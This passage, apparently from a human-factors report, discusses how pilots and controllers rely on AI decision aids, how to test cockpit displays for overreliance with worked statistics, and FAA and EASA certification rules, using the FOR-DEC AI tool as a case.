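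Controllers still read at least some of the advice in complex traffic. They took 5.8 seconds to respond to a colleague's solution and 4.5 seconds to respond to their own, so they seem to have noticed when a solution was unfamiliar. They may also have accepted more advice because they needed more help. The experiment can't distinguish that sensible response from careless acceptance, since none of the advice was deliberately wrong.

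High workload also changes which parts of a display people use. Busy pilots in NASA's descent study forgot the predicted-path line, and hurried pilots in the diversion experiment checked little beyond the nearest airports. Operators under pressure seem to keep using familiar, prominent information and stop using anything they have to search for, open or compare.

Operators under high workload can miss secondary information, which is often what would reveal bad advice. Suppose a landing display shows "Runway 13" in large type and puts the age of the wind data on another page. A pilot with time to spare may notice that the wind report is an hour old, but a busy pilot sees only the runway. For the busy pilot, a display that includes reasons works as a plain command display. Important doubts therefore belong beside the advice, for example "Runway 13, old wind data".

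A higher workload can also lower reliance if the advice takes effort to request or interpret.

### Adapting the display or keeping it the same

Designers can respond to these differences by letting operators change settings, simplifying the display when workload rises, or adapting the advice to each person. All three make the display less predictable for other people who use it.

#### Settings that operators choose

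Adjustable settings work best where several answers are equally safe. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust some parameters of an otherwise optimised aid, and they consider preferred separation the most promising. A controller could choose 8 nautical miles instead of 10, while the software enforced the legal minimum. This would need much less data than a personal model, and everyone could see the chosen value.

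An alert threshold is different, because one setting may be much more dangerous than another. Suppose one pilot sets a storm warning to appear at 10% and another at 40%. At a 25% risk, only the first would see a warning, even if they were in the same cockpit. The pilots Knecht studied differed widely in the risk they would accept, which is a reason for an airline to agree on one threshold rather than let each pilot choose.

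Letting people choose their display did not improve accuracy in the Australian experiments with uncrewed vehicles. Choosing also takes time, so crews should do it before the flight or shift.

#### Displays that respond to workload

Software could estimate workload from an operator's eye movements, heart rate or control inputs and hide secondary information when workload rises. A busy pilot would then not have to search a crowded screen, but the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

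Suppose workload is too high for the full display in 100 of every 1,000 minutes, and the software detects 90% of those minutes but also wrongly detects high workload in 10% of the other 900. It would simplify the display correctly in 90 minutes and unnecessarily in another 90, so half of the simplifications would take information away from a pilot who had time to use it. It would also leave the full display up in 10 of the busy minutes.

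When a display simplifies under high workload, the change takes attention just when the operator has least to spare. A pilot may look for the fuel reading in its usual place and find it gone. The software may also switch back and forth between the simple and full displays, because the simple one could lower the measured workload enough to bring the full one back.

A known event is a safer trigger for simplifying the display than an estimate of the pilot's mental state. The display could switch to a short emergency page whenever an engine fails or the time to a limit drops below 30 seconds. Crews could practise the change and expect it. The emergency page should remove detail without moving the main readings.

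#### Advice for people who rely on it too much

Software could also track how often each operator follows wrong advice, then show overreliant operators more evidence or delay the recommendation. The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gives some support for this, because overreliant people did better on hard puzzles when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. Marusich and colleagues similarly argue for AI that adapts to people's traits, citing work in which cues helped people adjust trust that was too high or too low.

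Identifying the right people is difficult because each pilot sees few wrong recommendations. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a pilot will see about ten wrong recommendations in 200. If the pilot follows four of those ten, their true rate of following wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A simulator can present wrong advice more often, but pilots who expect errors there may check more carefully than they do in flight.

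Measures that force people to think before accepting advice may not help those who need them most. Marusich and colleagues cite research in which such measures helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. An instructor could instead show pilots their own records after a simulator session, which would address the habit of accepting advice without thinking and wouldn't change what pilots see in an emergency.

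Westin and colleagues propose that a new aid match each controller's style at first, then gradually suggest better solutions as trust grows. This could make the aid easier to introduce, but controllers would have learned to trust it while its advice matched their own methods, which would prepare them poorly to judge advice that doesn't. They should at least know when the aid's advice starts to differ from their methods.

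#### One display for everyone

A standard display is most useful when people share the work. If a captain says "confidence is high", "high" needs to mean the same thing on the first officer's screen. A standard also lets instructors teach one set of responses and leaves pilots who change aircraft with less to relearn. The weather display is an obvious candidate. According to *Skills gap*, a report from the US pilots' association AOPA, FAA research could encourage the industry to standardise the colours and symbols for cockpit weather and the position of the time stamp.

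Westin, whose experiment gives the strongest support for matched advice, also notes that uniform methods may suit flight decks better. Air traffic control has more room for personal solutions, but controllers regularly hand their traffic to someone else. The incoming controller has to understand what the previous one was doing and why, and advice in an unfamiliar personal style could make that harder.

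For time-critical work, the evidence favours giving all operators the same layout, wording and alert thresholds, and allowing personal settings only where the options are equally safe. Personal settings should be visible at handover. An incoming controller who sees "Separation set to 8 miles" would know why the aid is suggesting smaller turns than usual, and could change the setting before the next conflict.

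## Testing a display and meeting the rules

If every crew uses the same layout, wording and thresholds, a mistake in any of them reaches every crew. A designer therefore needs good evidence before finalizing the design, and a regulator will ask to see it.

### What to compare

A fair test runs the same scenarios with the operator alone, with the aid alone, and with both together. Comparing pilots with and without the display shows whether it helps them, but not whether they do better with it than the aid does alone. In the experiment with drone-network alerts, explanations mostly brought people up to the accuracy they could have reached by accepting every verdict. Engineers can score the aid alone by replaying each scenario and carrying out the aid's first recommendation after a standard delay, such as the five seconds that TCAS allows.

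To find out whether one part of a display, such as a confidence figure, helps pilots, the experimenter has to compare a group that sees the advice with the figure to another group that sees the same advice without it.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant that follows the pilot's radio exchanges with controllers on the ground and supports decisions in cruise. Pilots faced three flight situations, each once with the assistant and once without, while researchers recorded how the pilots divided their attention (DLR, 2025). Comparing each pilot's runs with and without the assistant is useful when pilots are few and differ widely. A design like this can measure overreliance only if the assistant is wrong in some of the runs.

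Experimenters therefore have to plant several kinds of error, because pilots may catch one kind and miss another. The aid could use an old wind report, leave out a fact (like the diverted traffic at Hanover) or recommend a runway that has just gone out of reach. Experimenters should also test it on problems it was not designed for.

Real emergencies are a good source of such problems. Mosier and colleagues describe American Airlines Flight 1400, an MD-82 that had an engine fire just after leaving St. Louis in September 2007. A starter valve had stuck open and a warning light came on, but the pilots weren't sure what the light meant and didn't open the checklist for it. The fire alert sounded moments later, and they interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning. This delayed steps such as shutting off the engine's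 fuel, and the delay contributed to further hydraulic and electrical failures. A test that presents one fault at a time in a quiet simulator would miss most of this, so the experimenter should have radio calls and the cabin crew interrupt the pilots at bad moments.

### What to measure

Timing should start at the first sign of the problem and stop at the first correct action. The share of operators who act in time is a better measure than the average response time, which can hide the late responses that matter most. Suppose five pilots have 15 seconds to act. With one display they take 5, 6, 7, 8 and 30 seconds, and with another they take 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14. The first display has the better average (11.2 seconds against 12.8), but one of the pilots using it acts too late.

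The outcome needs its own measure, such as whether the aircraft stalled or reached the runway. Pilots can rate their workload on the NASA-TLX straight after each run, but a single rating can't show which seconds of the run were hardest. Airspeed errors and missed radio calls can help locate those moments.

Eye tracking helps to explain mistakes. If a pilot followed advice based on an old wind report, the recording shows whether the pilot looked at the report's time before acting. The time may need to move next to the advice if the pilot never looked at it, or may need a clearer label if the pilot looked but didn't react. *AI in Civil Aviation*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, warns that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. Experimenters can check for this by counting glances out of the window and at the basic instruments.

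The simulator also has to record what was on the screen at each moment, or nobody can tell afterwards whether a pilot rejected the advice or followed an earlier version of it. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies EASA's guidance on such logs to an AI-enabled simulation of UK airspace. Under this guidance, logs should run throughout the simulation, contain enough information to identify deviations and be easy to retrieve.

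### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Every decision falls into one of four cells:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

A single agreement rate mixes the two cells in the left column. Here is an invented test in which the aid gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, with an old display and then a new one:

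| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 64 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Overall agreement with the aid | 72 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With the new display, operators agree with the advice more often and are more accurate overall, but they catch only 30% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. They reject good advice 10 fewer times (6 instead of 16) and follow bad advice 6 more times (14 instead of 8). The new display is therefore worse overall if following bad advice does more than about 1.7 (10/6) times as much harm as rejecting good advice. If it does five times as much, and rejecting good advice counts as one unit of harm, the total rises from 16 + 5 × 8 = 56 units to 6 + 5 × 14 = 76.

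The measure d′, used earlier for alerts, can be applied here by taking H as the share of correct advice that operators follow and F as the share of wrong advice they follow. It falls from 1.09 to 0.92, which means operators have become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. They have also become much more willing to agree with the aid. They make exactly as many correct decisions as the aid would have made alone, which is why the test needs to compare their results with the aid's.

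In the table, every rejection of wrong advice counts as a success, but a pilot may turn down a bad runway and pick a worse one. The aid also gets credit when the pilot would have made the same choice without it. Recording the pilot's first choice before the advice appears would separate those cases, but earlier experiments showed that deciding first can itself change how people use the advice. Results from the operator-alone group avoid that problem.

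### What eight or twelve pilots can show

Professional pilots are expensive and hard to recruit, so many cockpit experiments have only a handful in each group. In *Beyond Recommendations*, six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations (75%) chose Hanover without considering traffic. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, is 35% to 97%. If it had been nine of twelve pilots, also 75%, the interval would be 43% to 95%. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 72 pilots.

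A test with eight pilots per group can still detect a very large difference. Only one of the eight pilots with the plain table made the same mistake, compared with six of the eight with the other display. If the two displays were equivalent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups). The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the interval around the measured difference of 62.5 percentage points runs from roughly 14 to 83.

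With so few pilots, moderate differences are hard to distinguish from chance. Four of the eight pilots with continuous hints made the mistake, compared with one who had the plain table, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 28% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the hints misled anyone.

A test in which no one makes an error is even easier to misread. If none of eight pilots follows a piece of wrong advice, the true rate of following it could still be as high as 31%. With twelve pilots, it could be as high as 22%. A finding of "no significant increase in errors" from a test that small is very weak evidence that the display is safe.

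Having each pilot fly more often helps less than it seems to, because one pilot's runs resemble each other. A common correction is:

Effective number of runs = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of pilots, m is the number of runs each pilot flies, and ρ is how alike one pilot's runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Twelve pilots flying 20 runs each make 240 runs. If ρ is 0.3, those 240 runs give about as much information as one run from each of 36 pilots.

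### Rare failures

A good aid's errors are hard to study because they are rare. To show with 95% confidence that harmful errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs with no harmful errors, which is far more than any simulator study with pilots includes.

Testers can assess the aid and the crew separately. Engineers can run the aid alone on thousands of recorded or simulated cases to estimate how often it is wrong, and the pilot study then estimates how often crews follow wrong advice. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 uses and crews follow 30% of its wrong advice, about 3 uses in 10,000 lead to a wrong action.

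That multiplication assumes that crews treat planted errors like real ones, but pilots who get wrong advice in 20% or 30% of runs will probably check more carefully than they would in service. A more realistic test would give each pilot a long series of correct advice followed by one error. Pilots are on guard after that error, so a test with twelve pilots would yield only twelve useful results.

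### Practice

Pilots get faster as they get used to the simulator, whatever is on the screen. Suppose a display saves 4 seconds, and everyone is 10 seconds faster in the second round. The display will seem to save 14 seconds if all the pilots fly without it first, and to add 6 seconds if they all fly with it first. If half fly in each order, the effect of practice cancels out, and the average saving is (14 − 6) / 2 = 4 seconds, the true figure. The pathology experiment described earlier used only one order.

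Alternating the order fails if the display teaches pilots a habit they keep after it is gone, such as checking the wind first. Separate groups avoid this problem but require more pilots. The experimenter also has to decide how much training to give. Too little makes a new display look bad, as may have happened with NASA's green line, which busy pilots forgot. A day in the simulator can't show whether pilots will stop checking the aid after a year, so some of the evidence has to come from airline service.

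### The rules already in force

Two rules for large aircraft apply to an installed cockpit display whether or not it contains AI. One of them, US regulation 25.1302, has been in force since 2013 and covers equipment that the flight crew uses. The manufacturer has to show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is for. Information must be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task, and crews must be able to use it in a way that suits the task's urgency. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

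Under the urgency requirement, a manufacturer would struggle to justify showing three percentages that take 15 seconds to compare on a page meant for a 30-second emergency. Predictability is harder to achieve with machine learning, because a small change in the readings can sometimes flip a model's answer.

The other rule, 25.1322, is the alerting regulation described earlier, which sets three alert levels and reserves certain colours. Europe's CS 25.1302 and CS 25.1322 set similar requirements. None of these rules sets a minimum share of wrong advice that crews must catch.

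The two display rules are unlikely to change soon. In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad update of its standards for large aircraft, partly to write frequently used exemptions and special conditions into the rules. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) lists changes to such things as emergency exits, lavatory fire protection and thrust-reverser controls, but mentions neither display rule.

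### EASA's proposals for AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyze it or make decisions. A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight, and a Level 3 system works with little or no human intervention in real time. Most of the displays described so far would be Level 1.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says a second proposal will connect this framework to the existing aviation rules.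 EASA lists regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and aerodromes in its terms of reference for the work.

The general proposal is not yet law. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA still hadn't responded to the comments. Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can set special conditions for a particular project. EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying guidance from its concept papers to certification projects this way.

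EASA (2026) published its newest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper adds AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, and extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be somewhere else or absent. Issue 02, EASA's March 2024 guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, is probably more relevant to a display that leaves the decision to the crew.

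#### Explanation, confidence and oversight

In a September paper summarising its approach for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that users need information about a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs", and that "the level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context". That wording would allow a short display. A crew with ten seconds might see only the wind that the planner assumed, while an investigator gets the full record.

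An explanation also has to be valid, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* cites as one of EASA's objectives. The paper proposes to check validity by having people assess the AI's plans. In the simulated airspace, the software would present those plans as the flight strips that controllers already use.

The September paper warns that operators may "over-trust or under-trust system outputs" and expects evidence about performance limits, but it does not require the display to show confidence as a percentage. A manufacturer could meet those expectations with a well-calibrated confidence figure or a notice that the aid is outside its tested range. If it chose the figure, it would need to show that the figure was accurate and that crews used it well.

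EASA is firmest on human oversight. It asks for "a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery", and adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". To answer that, a manufacturer has to show that crews notice the error and reach the override button in time, not just that the button exists.

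EASA applies related reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs a level of qualification that matches the risk. The same reasoning would be demanding in a cockpit, since a pilot with ten seconds can't fully verify the output.

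### The FAA's position

The FAA sets out its position mainly in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the roadmap has seven guiding principles, including working through existing civil aviation processes. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that it gives no dates. EASA, by contrast, expects in its own roadmap that pilots will have AI assistance this decade and that fully autonomous airliners will arrive around 2050.

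The FAA also issued draft guidance in August 2026 on touchscreen and voice controls in cockpits, which matters to any aid that crews operate by touch or speech (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands*). In June the FAA and EASA agreed to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

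### What evidence FOR-DEC AI would need

The cockpit decision tool FOR-DEC AI is a useful test case. It was a finalist at EASA AI Days in September 2026, but that did not mean EASA had approved it. EASA invited developers to fill in a questionnaire, considered the first 50 entries and took the top ten to Cologne, where attendees voted for the medals.

Kairos Aeroespacial claims in an undated brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, that it has validated the tool in an A350 simulator and that the tool fully aligns with the objectives of EASA's roadmap. The brochure does not give the number of crews, an error rate or a comparison with crews who lacked the tool.

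A regulator would first need to know what the tool decides. Kairós says that the pilot remains the decision-maker, but the brochure describes the fourth step, "Decision", as "select optimal response strategy". If the crew does the selecting, the tool organises information. If the software does it, the crew is looking at a recommendation, with all the risks of overreliance that come with one. EASA's suggested questions lead to evidence such as this:

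| EASA's area of questioning | Evidence for this tool |
|---|---|
| Intended function | A list of the emergencies it covers and those in which crews should not use it |
| Safety impact | Results when its advice is wrong, incomplete or out of date |
| AI assurance | Error rates and calibration for each kind of emergency, including kinds absent from the training data |
| Human role | Times and errors of full crews with other work to do |
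| Operational monitoring | A way to spot worsening advice or growing overreliance in service |

A crew given the tool might do better than an unaided crew simply because the tool prompted them to follow the steps of the FOR-DEC routine. Airlines already teach this routine without software, so the fair comparison is with crews who work through it aloud or from a card. A third group could use the tool with its ranking of options switched off, to show whether the ranking helps.

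The two pilots in an airliner influence each other, so the sample size is the number of crews. A study with 24 pilots has twelve crews, and its uncertainty intervals are as wide as those for any sample of twelve. Kairós could use such a study to find large problems and then test more crews on the few scenarios where wrong advice would be most dangerous.

The scenarios should vary in how much time the crew has. In the brochure's example, a captain faces smoke in the cockpit and the tool brings order "within seconds". If each of the six steps took only 5 seconds to read and confirm, the crew would spend 30 seconds on the tool while also putting on oxygen masks and flying the aircraft. A 30-second delay would hardly matter in a medical diversion. A regulator might reasonably accept the tool for the diversion and keep it off the screen during the first minute of a fire.

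The rules that apply also depend on whether the tool is installed in the aircraft or runs on a portable device. Kairós describes it as compatible with electronic flight bags, the tablets on which crews keep charts and manuals. Regulation 25.1302 covers installed equipment, so an app on a portable tablet could fall outside it, and more of the scrutiny would then come when regulators approve the airline's operations. The FAA and EASA agreed in June to expand the use of portable devices in the cockpit. In an emergency, the crew would read the same advice on a tablet as on an installed display, so the case for testing the tool with wrong advice is equally strong for both.

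Once the tool is in service, the airline could record each recommendation, whether the crew followed it and which action later proved right. Suppose crews follow 80% of the advice in the first year and 95% in the third, while its accuracy stays at 90%. In the third year, they would have followed at least half of the wrong recommendations, even if they followed every correct one.
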